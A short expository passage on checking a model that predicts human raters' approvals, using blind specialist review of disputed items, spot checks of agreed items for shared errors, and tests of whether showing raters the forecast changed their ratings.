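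When a blind judgment differs from the forecast, one of the two is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The corrected figure of 80% estimates how many answers people would approve unaided, and fewer or more may deserve approval. To check, the company could send the 60 disputed items to specialists with more time and better sources, without telling them which verdict came from the model. If the specialists agree with the raters on 45 of the 60, the predictor is wrong on at least 9% of items. If they agree with the raters on only 15, that minimum falls to 3%, and the raters were wrong in most of the disputes.

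The specialists should also check some of the 440 items on which the raters and the predictor agreed. A predictor that has learned from people who like fluent answers will tend to approve the same wrong tax deadlines they do, and comparing its judgments with theirs will never reveal these shared errors.

For questions of taste or value, there may be no specialist whose opinion should overrule the rater's. Raters may not even have a settled opinion beforehand, if people form their preferences while rating. Comparing ratings made with and without seeing the model's forecast still shows how much the forecast changed what raters said.
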